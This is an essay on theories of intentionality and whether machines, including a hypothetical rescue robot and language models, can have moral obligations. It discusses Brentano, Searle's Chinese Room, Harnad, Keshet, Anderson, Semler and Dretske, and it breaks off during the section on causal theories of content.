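# Naturalised theories of intentionality and whether machines can have moral obligations

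## The question and the argument behind it

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about rain and a photograph can be about Paris, but rain and Paris are not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing at a target, and it has no special tie to intending to do something. An intention is just one kind of mental state with intentionality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* also lists beliefs, hopes, judgments, love and hatred. The content of an intentional state is what it presents. For example, the belief that it is raining has the content that it is raining, and this content determines when the belief is true.

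No explanation of intentionality in purely natural terms has won general acceptance. Some people conclude from this that nobody can build a machine that has moral obligations. They reason that having a moral obligation requires thoughts about what one ought to do, and that nobody knows what makes a thought be about anything.

The following case tests that reasoning. A rescue robot stands beside a pond in which a child is drowning. Its camera detects the child, it has arms and a float, and nothing blocks its way. Most onlookers would say that the robot ought to pull the child out. They might mean only that a working robot of that type would do so, as when someone says that the kettle ought to have boiled by now, or they might be talking about the duties of the robot's owners. The harder claim is that the robot itself has a moral obligation and would have to answer for failing to meet it. A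 moral agent is a being that can have such obligations and be answerable for failing to meet them.

### Brentano's two puzzles

The philosopher Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874 with his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is.

One puzzle is that a thought can be about something that does not exist. Suppose a woman passes the pond at dusk, sees a large doll floating face down, and believes that a child is drowning. An ordinary relation holds only between things that exist (the robot cannot stand beside a pond that is not there), yet her belief seems to relate her to a child who does not exist. Brentano wrote in 1911 that the thinker must exist but the object of the thought need not, and he proposed to call the link "quasi-relational", though the term does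 not solve the puzzle.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, reject the suggestion that she is thinking about the idea in her mind because that idea does exist. They use the example of the sea god Poseidon. Anyone can believe that the idea of Poseidon exists without believing in Poseidon. Likewise, the woman at the pond does not want to pull an idea out of the water. On an evening when a real child is there, her belief is about that child, not about something in her head.

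The other puzzle is that a thought presents its object under one description and not another. Suppose the child in the pond is the mayor's daughter and the woman does not know it. If she is standing ten metres from the child, she is also standing ten metres from the mayor's daughter. But she can believe that the child is drowning without believing that the mayor's daughter is drowning. Gottlob Frege worked on this problem in 1892. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm made it one of his three marks of a sentence that reports an intentional state. A true report of this kind can become false when one name is replaced with another name for the same thing. The mark is rough because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, sentences about laws of nature can also become false this way, and laws of nature are not about anything.

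Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that, contrary to the usual account, Brentano's 1874 book has nothing to do with thoughts about things that do not exist. "Inexistence" there meant existence *in* the mental act. Brentano believed at the time that science studies only appearances, so his theory did not need the contrast between a real child and an imagined one. He took up the puzzle about missing objects in his 1911 appendix, after he had accepted that thoughts can reach real things outside themselves. Crane also objects to the habit, which he traces to W. V. O. Quine and Hartry Field, of reading Brentano as an opponent of modern physicalism, the view that everything is physical. This matters for machines because Brentano used "physical phenomena" to mean colours, sounds and warmth as they appear to us, so his denial that they have intentionality was not a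 claim about brains or robots.

Both puzzles are especially acute for thoughts about obligation. The rescue the robot ought to carry out has not happened and may never happen, so a thought that one ought to carry it out is about something that does not yet exist. How the thought describes the situation also matters. A control program might register "object of class 7 at four metres, retrieve" without representing the object as a child, or the retrieval as something one ought to do.

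### Original and derived intentionality

Something has derived intentionality if it is about something else only because people use or interpret it that way. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The ink marks are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate. A state has original intentionality, which some authors call "intrinsic", if what it is about doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation or use. Many philosophers think that human thoughts must have original intentionality, because people couldn't give meaning to ink marks unless their own thoughts were already about something.

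Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived intentionality in a machine with an American drinks dispenser. The dispenser goes into a certain state when a customer inserts a quarter, and sometimes also when a customer inserts a worthless metal slug. Accepting the slug is a mistake only because of the purposes of the dispenser's designers and owners. Panama's quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 came from American mints and matched the quarter in size, weight and metal. If the dispenser were moved to Panama, the same state would count as correct when a Panamanian coin caused it and as an error when an American quarter did, even though nothing inside the dispenser had changed.

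The same reasoning applies to the rescue robot. Its software raises an alarm when the camera image resembles a child in the water, which is what its engineers meant the alarm to stand for. If the robot is sold to a training centre where instructors throw in child-sized dummies for it to fetch, the alarm comes to stand for a dummy, and a real child who fell in would trigger a false alarm. If the alarm's meaning depends only on its designers' intentions and its users' purposes, the robot has only derived intentionality.

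Dennett and Haugeland do not accept the conclusion many readers draw from such cases, that no artefact could ever have the sort of intentionality people have. They call it a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". The approach they find most promising denies that even human mental states have original intentionality. Dennett's own reason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, is that natural selection produced whatever intentionality we have, so no sharp line divides our case from that of artefacts. Any argument that relies on this distinction is therefore open to dispute.

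### What a naturalised theory would have to do

A naturalised theory of intentionality explains what gives a state its content without relying on any unexplained notion of meaning, reference or correctness. Fred Dretske described the job as learning to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour". It doesn't help to say that the robot's alarm means "child" because the engineers meant it to, since this explains the alarm's content by appeal to the content of the engineers' intentions.

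The theory must also allow for misrepresentation, which is harder than avoiding circularity. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. If the alarm meant whatever sets it off, its meaning would include the dolls that sometimes set it off, and it could never be wrong. A theory that makes error impossible cannot explain belief, because beliefs can be false. The two puzzles also require the theory to cover thoughts about rescues that never take place, and to distinguish the thought of the child from the thought of the mayor's daughter.

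Quine thought the attempt to naturalise intentionality was hopeless and posed a dilemma. Either we keep talk of beliefs and desires as an independent science and give up the view that everything is physical, or we keep that view and treat talk of beliefs as baseless. Naturalisers want to avoid both options. Some of their developed proposals start from the information that one state carries about another, and others start from biological function. In 1987 Dennett and Haugeland found "a striking lack of received wisdom" on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which covers work up to 2018, still presents the leading proposals alongside serious doubts from Donald Davidson, Saul Kripke, John McDowell, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge.

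### Three ways of entertaining an obligation

To "entertain an obligation" can mean three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Grasping an obligation means having a thought whose content is that one ought to do something. The woman who mistook the doll for a child grasped an obligation because she thought she ought to wade in.

Being under an obligation means that one ought to do something, whether or not one thinks so. A lifeguard who never looks up from a novel is under an obligation to the child in the pond but is unaware of it. If obligations depend on the facts, the woman in the doll case had no obligation, although she thought she ought to save someone, because there was nobody to save.

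Acting on an obligation means doing something *because* one ought to. A man who rescues a child for a reward does what he ought to do, but he does not act on the obligation.

A successful rescue by the robot would show that its behaviour accords with an obligation, but would leave open whether the robot understood the obligation, acted on it, or had one at all. John Haugeland made a related point in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a conversation with Pagondiotis. On his account, ethical responsibility requires the ability to choose between obeying an instruction and doing what one ought to do. A robot that could not tell these apart would rescue the child or leave her there, depending on its instructions.

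Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, gives a well-known classification of four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design, such as an aircraft's ground-proximity warning. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has the features we normally ascribe to ourselves, including intentionality, consciousness and free will.

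The rescue robot is an implicit agent if a fixed routine sends it into the water. It would be an explicit agent if it could weigh saving the child against, say, saving a second swimmer, and justify its choice. Moor thinks that explicit agents are the right target for research and that full agents may never exist. He describes explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it, although he reserves intentionality for full agents. His scheme therefore allows a machine to do something like act on an obligation without literally having thoughts about anything, a possibility that the argument against machine obligations has to rule out.

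### The blocking argument

The argument's premises come from separate debates about ethics, meaning and engineering. The numbered version is a reconstruction, and its wording should not be attributed to any single author.

1. A being under an obligation must be able to act on it.
2. Acting on an obligation requires grasping it.
3. Grasping an obligation requires original intentionality.
4. There is no accepted naturalised theory of original intentionality.
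5. What we have no theory of, we cannot build.

Therefore we cannot build a machine that has moral obligations.

Premises 1 to 3 connect obligation to meaning, starting from the principle that "ought implies can", or that a being ought to do something only if it is able to. The robot is plainly able to pull the child out, but premise 1 also requires that it be able to do so because it ought to. Under premise 2, acting for that reason takes a thought with the right content, and under premise 3 the content must be the robot's own. The reason for premise 3 is that a borrowed "I ought to save her" would be like the alarm at the training centre, in that a change of owner could turn it into a thought about dummies.

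Premises 4 and 5 shift the argument from what the robot needs to what we know, but there is a gap between them. Premise 4 is about an *accepted* theory, while premise 5 is about having no theory at all. One of the disputed proposals might already be correct, and an engineer could work from it before philosophers agree. To close the gap, a defender has to read premise 4 more strongly, as the claim that nobody has a theory good enough to build from.

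The claim that the lack of a theory "blocks" such machines is also ambiguous. It could mean that a machine with moral obligations is impossible. Premises 4 and 5 cannot establish this, because they are about our knowledge, and a thing can exist even if we don't know how it works. The impossibility claim needs a further premise, such as that no purely physical thing could have original intentionality. If human beings are purely physical, that premise would imply that they lack original intentionality too.

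A weaker reading is that we cannot design such a machine, meaning we cannot set out to make one and know what to put in it. This reading best fits the wording of premise 5. It allows that a machine could come to have obligations by accident, or through a process its makers do not understand.

The weakest reading of the argument is that we could not tell that we had a machine with moral obligations. If the robot wades in, pulls the child out and reports that it did so because it ought to, nobody can say without a theory of content whether the report has a meaning of its own or only the meaning that listeners give it. On this reading the argument limits only what we can know about machines, not what they can be. That limit would still matter a good deal to anyone deciding whether to hold the robot responsible.

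### Where the views part

Philosophers who explain meaning by information and causes, or by biological function and learning, reject the strong form of premise 4 because they think a workable theory exists, at least in outline. Those who hold that meaning already involves norms tend to accept premise 4 and to think it will always hold, since on their view no description free of norms could capture content. They can still resist premise 5 if a machine could be subject to the relevant norms without anyone having reduced those norms to something else.

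Dennett rejects premise 3 because he thinks nobody has original intentionality, so grasping an obligation cannot require it. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that a moral agent must have intentional states. But he thinks it is enough that a system has the right functional states and that others can suitably interpret them as intentional, so he does not need premise 3 either. His doubts about designed machines concern their autonomy. People who think outward behaviour is enough for moral agency usually go further and reject premise 2, because on their view a robot that reliably responds to moral considerations needs no inner grasp of them.

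Premise 1 is false if an obligation requires only the ability to do the act, and not the ability to do it because one ought to. Premise 5 is false if people can make things they do not understand. If language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, already have states about the world, then engineers have built at least some of what premise 5 rules out.

John Searle, the best-known defender of the view that computers have only borrowed meaning, fits none of these positions. He would keep premise 3 but not premise 5. In a passage that Gudmunsen reprints, Searle accepts that an artefact could think if its makers duplicated the causes of human thought. He denies only that running a program could be enough.

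## The view that machines have only borrowed meaning

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) uses the Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that running a program is never enough for thought. If he is right, the rescue robot's alarm has only the meaning that its makers and users give it, and so does any "I ought to save her" that its software prints.

Searle argues against a position he calls strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them too. His example is software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the software can answer no, as a person would, although the story never mentions whether he ate it.

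### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more English rules that tell him which characters to hand back. He follows the rules by looking only at the characters' shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the characters he hands back answers and the English rules a program.

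With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those. A reader outside the room would find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. For the Chinese stories, he has everything that a computer gets from the program. If running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make a computer understand it either.

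The argument applies to any program, however sophisticated. A language model's calculations are arithmetic, and in principle a person could do them with pencil and paper and produce fluent Chinese without understanding it.

According to the systems reply, the man is part of a larger system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders respond that he would contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle thinks the two would be nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if inputs,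 outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things too, since they process information at some level of description.

This answer is less convincing than the original story. The man will say no if someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, but the memorised rules will produce a yes if someone asks him in Chinese. Searle trusts the English answer, but it isn't obvious why that answer should settle the matter for everything that goes on in the man's head. His objection that his opponents' only evidence for a second understanding is the fluent output is stronger, since the dispute is about whether fluent output is good evidence. So the Chinese Room gives a strong reason not to infer understanding from fluent answers, but it doesn't prove that no program could produce understanding.

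The robot reply, which is closer to the case at the pond, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. If this were the rescue robot, it would lift the child out of the water while the man inside matched shapes, unaware of the child or the water.

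Another reply supposes that a program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man running the simulation by opening and closing valves on a huge set of water pipes, and he finds no understanding in the man or the pipes. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but leaves out the causal powers that produce intentionality. He thinks other materials might have the same powers, but that only research could settle this, just as only research could settle whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. But he doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers matter, so an engineer can't use his account to check whether a new device has them.

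### Symbols and the world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad turned the difficulty into a question about design. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. A learner who already speaks another language might decipher them, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but a learner with no first language has nothing to start from. Harnad thinks a system made only of symbols is in this second position. The symbol grounding problem is how its symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

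Harnad's proposed solution builds meaning from the senses in three stages. Iconic representations are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on sense organs, which let a system tell two horses apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, which lets the system identify a horse and attach a name to it. In the third stage, the system combines names into descriptions. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad suggests that neural networks could learn the features needed for the second stage.

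This design is harder to dismiss than the robot reply. In Searle's robot, the camera's output reaches the man as more Chinese symbols. The first two stages of Harnad's system do not consist of symbols, so a man who only matched symbols would not be doing everything the system does. Harnad admits that a system could pass his tests and still lack subjective meaning, though he thinks the tests are as close as anyone can get.

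A rescue robot that has learned from many images to pick out children in water has begun to ground the words "child" and "water". "Ought" is harder to ground because no sensory pattern separates what one ought to do from what one ought not to do. Harnad expects the rest of language to come from combining grounded names, but many philosophers doubt that any combination of purely descriptive words could mean "ought". The robot might therefore have its own meanings for the words that describe the scene but not for "ought".

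It is also unclear how far the dictionary problem applies to language models. Harnad defines a symbol system strictly, as one with explicit rules and symbols that combine according to a formal syntax, and he does not count neural networks. Language models are neural networks, but they learn from text, so their position resembles the dictionary learner's. Anyone who cites Harnad against them has to argue that the resemblance is close enough for the problem to apply.

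### Designers and users

Johnson's argument is about where a computer comes from, regardless of what goes on inside it. In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson granted that computers have intentionality in one sense. Designers make them ready to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and users use that readiness. But Johnson held that this intentionality is always tied to that of the people who design and use the computer.

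She tests computers against a standard account of action with five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks that computers plausibly meet the last four and fail the first. They have no mental states, and even if we called their states mental, they would have no intendings to act that arise from freedom. She illustrates an intending with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not. The difference is that John freely formed an intending to act.

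Her account still makes computers part of morality. A landmine that kills a child years after a war goes off without anyone's help, but it isn't morally neutral like a falling rock, because someone designed it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. She says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better techniques as it goes. Its makers may not know exactly how it ends up working, but that only means they took a risk. She calls such things moral entities, not moral agents. If the rescue robot left the child in the water, her account would direct attention to the robot's engineers, owner and design.

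That is sensible advice about accountability, but it doesn't establish her stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. Some people had suggested that learning systems might have something like human freedom because their behaviour is not fully determined. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether a computer's indeterminacy resembles ours in the morally relevant way. If so, we should be unsure whether computers could be moral agents, and she gives no further reason to rule it out. Dependence on other people's intentions doesn't seem decisive either, since parents intentionally have and raise children who go on to act for themselves.

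### Keshet's argument about language models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the idea of borrowed meaning to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, the kind of agency in which actions express what the agent is committed to.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic (that is, original) intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
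3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot take actions as their own, so they lack this free will.

Therefore transformers are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

To support premise 1, Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because the deception expresses a commitment, however bad. For premise 2, he gives the example of someone who intends to keep a promise. She understands what she has committed to, can tell whether she has succeeded, and can stand by what she did or disown it. A system with only borrowed meaning might behave as if it had made a commitment, but it would have no point of view from which to recognise one. Anyone who thinks, as Gudmunsen does, that suitably interpretable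 functional states are enough for moral agency will reject this premise.

Premise 3 explains the paper's title. Keshet understands free will as acting for reasons and owning what one does. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one by a weighted random draw. This random draw is not a decision, though it means the same prompt can produce different replies.

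Keshet supports premise 4, the one about machines, in several ways. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token in human text, and he says this objective encodes statistical regularities in language use, not meaning or truth. He cites the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that signs depend on their differences from other signs, and says transformers capture those differences without access to anything beyond them. He follows Searle in claiming that manipulating symbols is not understanding, and Harnad in claiming that a system trained only on text is ungrounded. For models that also take in images or sound, he cites studies in which text dominated the output and the models described things that weren't there.

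But Keshet also says he is neutral about what intentionality is made of, and he allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical. If it is, a brain can presumably be described in terms of cells and signals alone, without reference to meaning, even though its thoughts are about things. So the fact that a transformer can be described mathematically without reference to meaning does not show that its states have no meaning of their own. To separate the two cases, Keshet would need an account of which physical processes have intrinsic intentionality, and he has declined to give one.

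The sources Keshet relies on don't fill this gap. Searle holds that no program is ever sufficient for understanding, but a reader who doubts Searle has no reason to accept premise 4 on his authority. Harnad thought that the right connection to the senses would solve the symbol grounding problem. If models that process images make poor use of them, that suggests weak grounding rather than none. Keshet replies to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, that matching human inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also appeal to the roles of inner states. His account of training also leaves out the further training on feedback, in which a model produces its own outputs and developers adjust it according to how well those outputs score. This feedback may not create meaning, but an argument from how models learn has to address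 it.

The second half of premise 4, about owning one's actions, depends less on what intentionality consists of. Keshet observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another. People do this too. He adds that a model cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding, but he reports no test of showing a model both statements and asking it to choose.

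Premise 4 is therefore largely an assumption. In places Keshet makes the weaker claim that there is no *evidence* that these systems understand anything or have a first-person perspective. Experiments on what language models represent could support or undermine that claim. If true, it would justify the weaker conclusion that nobody yet has good reason to hold a language model responsible.

### Consciousness as the source of meaning

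Searle and Keshet complain that a machine's states mean nothing *to the machine*. The theory of phenomenal intentionality makes that complaint precise. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as how pain feels. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, counts a theory as part of this family if it makes actual or potential phenomenal consciousness necessary for genuine, underived intentionality. Terence Horgan and John Tienson published an influential defence of the view in 2002, and Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have since developed versions of it.

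One argument for it starts from a problem Quine raised. Suppose speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. Their behaviour fits the translation "rabbit", but it fits "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts. The robot's alarm has the same problem, since "child" and "undetached part of a child" would send the robot to the same place in the pond. A person thinking about a rabbit seems to have no such doubt about her own thought, and defenders of phenomenal intentionality say the experience of thinking it settles what it is about. A critic can fairly ask how an experience could rule out rabbit parts. If the answer is that the experience is already one of thinking about whole rabbits, that answer assumes the content the experience was supposed to explain.

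Horgan and Tienson also ask us to imagine a brain in a vat that has always had exactly the experiences you have had. Suppose it seems to this brain that a child is drowning in a pond. The brain is wrong, but its mistake has content even though it has never had contact with children or ponds, so the content appears to come from the experience. Philosophers who think content depends on a history of contact with things will deny that the brain is thinking about children at all.

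Mendelovici objects to theories that identify what a state represents with what it tracks in the environment. When someone sees a blue wall, the experience presents a simple, uniform quality, but the state in her brain tracks a complicated way in which the surface reflects light. If the experience represents the simple quality, tracking cannot give it that content. Defenders of tracking theories can reply that the experience represents the reflectance without revealing its structure.

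Unconscious belief is the main problem for the whole approach. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. She relies on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to hold it. The same seems true of most moral beliefs most of the time. The woman who waded in after the doll, for example, believed that people ought to help drowning children long before she came near the pond.

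Some defenders reply that an unconscious belief has content because it could become conscious. They then have to explain why the belief is about Switzerland *now*, while nobody is thinking it, which may bring back the functional explanation they wanted to avoid. Kriegel instead holds that unconscious states get their content through interpretation, and Mendelovici traces the content of standing beliefs to what people ascribe to themselves. On both proposals the content is derived. If either is right, a person can act on an obligation while relying on beliefs whose content is not original, and premise 3 of the blocking argument should require original content only in some of an agent's thoughts, not in every thought that goes into acting on an obligation.

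If phenomenal intentionality is true, premise 4 of the blocking argument becomes much harder to dispute, because a naturalised theory of original content would have to include a theory of consciousness. Anderson reports that most philosophers expect to explain intentionality in functional terms, though they disagree about the details, but that there is far less confidence about consciousness. However, someone can share Searle's doubts about programs without tying understanding to consciousness in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any natural language.

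### Moral status before meaning

Anderson goes further and argues that a machine can have genuine beliefs only if it is a moral patient, meaning something that deserves moral concern. He argues against functional theories on which a state's content depends on the information it carries and the role it plays. His main example is Robby, a robot from 2050 that meets every condition of such a theory but has no conscious experience.

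A man named John supports 25 relatives and has spent the family fortune on Robby, a robot that mines a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, John moves Robby to another planet, where conditions distort its sensors so that it "detects" C1 exactly when an industrial solvent, C2, is present. Robby reports four kilograms of C1 half a metre down when there are forty pounds of C2 fifty feet down. John fixes this with two cheap translation modules. One turns Robby's outgoing sentences about C1 into true sentences about C2, and the other turns incoming sentences about C2 back into sentences about C1 before they reach Robby's central system.

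Robby wants to mine C2 if the modules are parts of it, but C1 if they are devices attached from outside. Anderson says that a functional theory gives us no non-arbitrary way to decide where Robby ends, and he calls this the composition problem.

He then describes the same arrangement with a human being. A kidnapper takes Sally to an alien planet, where her senses fail so that she believes she is at home growing flowers. She is actually mining C2, and two implants translate what she says and hears. Nobody would accept the kidnapper's claim that Sally now wants to mine C2 and that the implants belong to her. If she finds out after fifty years and protests that she thought she was growing plants, she means plants. Anderson thinks we can say this because Sally has conscious states that matter morally, and these determine both what she means and which devices are foreign to her. Robby has no such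 states, so its words mean whatever John finds it useful for them to mean.

The two cases are a problem for any theory based only on present behaviour and information, but it is less clear that moral status solves it. Sally's protest is justified because she already wanted to grow flowers, so the wrong done to her seems to depend on the content of her desire and cannot also be what gives the desire that content. Her conscious states alone may give it that content. Anderson says that if consciousness is the only source of intrinsic moral value, his theory and phenomenal intentionality pick out the same beings. A defender of a functional theory could also appeal to history, since John built Robby's detector to find C1 and added the modules later. Anderson also admits that his argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that a robot complex enough to meet the functional conditions would have to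 be conscious.

If he is right, the first question about the rescue robot becomes whether it is the kind of thing people have obligations to, because it could not have obligations to the child otherwise.

### Whether moral agency itself needs consciousness

Some philosophers make consciousness a condition of moral agency without relying on a theory of meaning. Himma says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles and seeing which facts make a principle relevant. He thinks it reasonable to hold that both capacities presuppose consciousness, because praise, blame, reward and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel such things as pride and shame.

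This reason better supports a claim about how to treat an agent than one about what an agent must be able to do. It might be pointless to scold a robot that can't feel shame, yet still true that the robot ought to have saved the child.

Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are "moral zombies". As Semler reports her view, a moral agent has to feel the pull of moral reasons. It needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have experienced every kind of pain. When people consider an action, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this motivates what they do.

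Semler replies by imagining a robot built to be a moral agent, with every capacity we can give it except phenomenal consciousness. On Semler's account, moral agency requires four core capacities, and the robot could have all of them. It could act intentionally, since intentions and many desires have no particular feel. It could have moral concepts. Its concept of pain, for example, would cover what pain does, why people avoid it and why causing it is bad, and would lack only what pain feels like. It could respond to moral reasons by treating the child's danger as a reason to go in, and by acting differently if the facts were different. It could also understand morality, in the sense that it could follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in its own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar new case.

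Semler disputes the idea that understanding requires at least some experience of pain, pointing out that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine its suffering. Someone who has never been a refugee can still grasp that being one matters morally. But the people in these examples are all conscious, and Semler acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. Semler therefore argues that opponents must explain what a small amount of experience adds. People who consider emotion central to responsibility already have an answer, and Semler accepts that they will not be convinced.

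A defender of phenomenal intentionality can object instead that Semler assumes a functional account of having a concept, on which a being that uses "pain" in all the right ways has the concept of pain. If original content requires consciousness, the unconscious robot's word "pain" has only borrowed meaning, and so do the reasons it gives for going into the water. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland does not answer this objection, because a belief can lack a feel of its own and still get its content from the conscious life of the person who holds it. Semler's argument is therefore strongest against people like Himma, who accept that a machine might have sophisticated computational abilities but also require consciousness.

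Removing that requirement would not make current systems moral agents. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states, whether such states are explained by inner representations or by interpretable behaviour. The thesis also distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. A future robot that was only the first kind of agent could do wrong by leaving the child in the pond, but it would make no sense to hold the robot responsible.

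## Meaning explained by information and causes

Searle and Keshet doubt that a machine's symbols could have any meaning of their own. Causal theories of content start from a kind of meaning that does not depend on a mind. Smoke in an empty forest means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean the tree lived twelve years. On these theories, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it, much as fire causes smoke.

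The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces modern causal theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it. Resemblance can't be the reason, because the photograph looks equally like both twins. The hard part is saying which causes are the right ones. A blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, but the thought isn't about the blow.

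### Dretske's definition of information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske started from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which measures amounts of information. For example, the throw of a die selects one of six equally likely results, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. But the theory deals mainly in averages, which leave out what any particular message is about. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske remarks that the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married have no meaningful average.

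He therefore defined the information that a single signal carries. A signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold:

- P(s is F, given r and k) = 1
- P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a property, and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The second condition excludes anything k already guarantees.

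The probabilities must come from a lawful connection, not a coincidence. A thermometer carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms are equally warm, because its reading would stay the same if the other room cooled. Information therefore shares a feature of thought that puzzled Brentano's successors. If the child in the pond happens to be the mayor's daughter, the robot's camera signal can carry the information that a child is in the water without carrying the information that the mayor's daughter is, because no law connects the two. But when a law does connect two properties, information is less fine-grained than belief. Any signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, though a person can believe the first without believing the second.

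Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make each of two facts 0.91 probable but leave their combination below 0.9, so it would carry the information that each was true but not that both were. Information could also be lost along a chain in which every link met the threshold. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, A may be only about 0.83 probable given C. Finally, nobody knows that a ball is red just because it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

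Suppes, in *Probability and information*, calls the requirement of a probability of 1 a mistake, though not a fatal one. One worry is that hardly anything has a probability of 1. Dretske replies that every measurement treats some conditions as fixed. For example, the spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go soft, but we ignore that possibility when we read the voltage from the needle.

### The disjunction problem

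Information in this sense can't be false. If the tank is empty, the gauge does not carry the information that the tank contains fuel, whatever the needle shows. Dretske says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries.

Suppose that a state H occurs 100 times in a farmer's brain. Horses trigger it 90 times, and cows on dark nights trigger it the other 10. Given H, the probability that a horse is there is 0.9, which is less than 1, so H does not carry the information that a horse is there. The probability that there is a horse *or a cow on a dark night* is 1. Without H it would be lower, because the farmer often looks at sheep or empty fields. H therefore carries the information that there is a horse or a cow on a dark night. If that is also its content,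 all 100 occurrences are correct, although we would naturally say that H means "horse" and that the farmer was wrong 10 times.

Further kinds of mistake would only add to H's content. If a donkey in fog also triggered H, then under the theory H's content would include donkeys in fog, and the farmer would still never be wrong. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known name, the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or".

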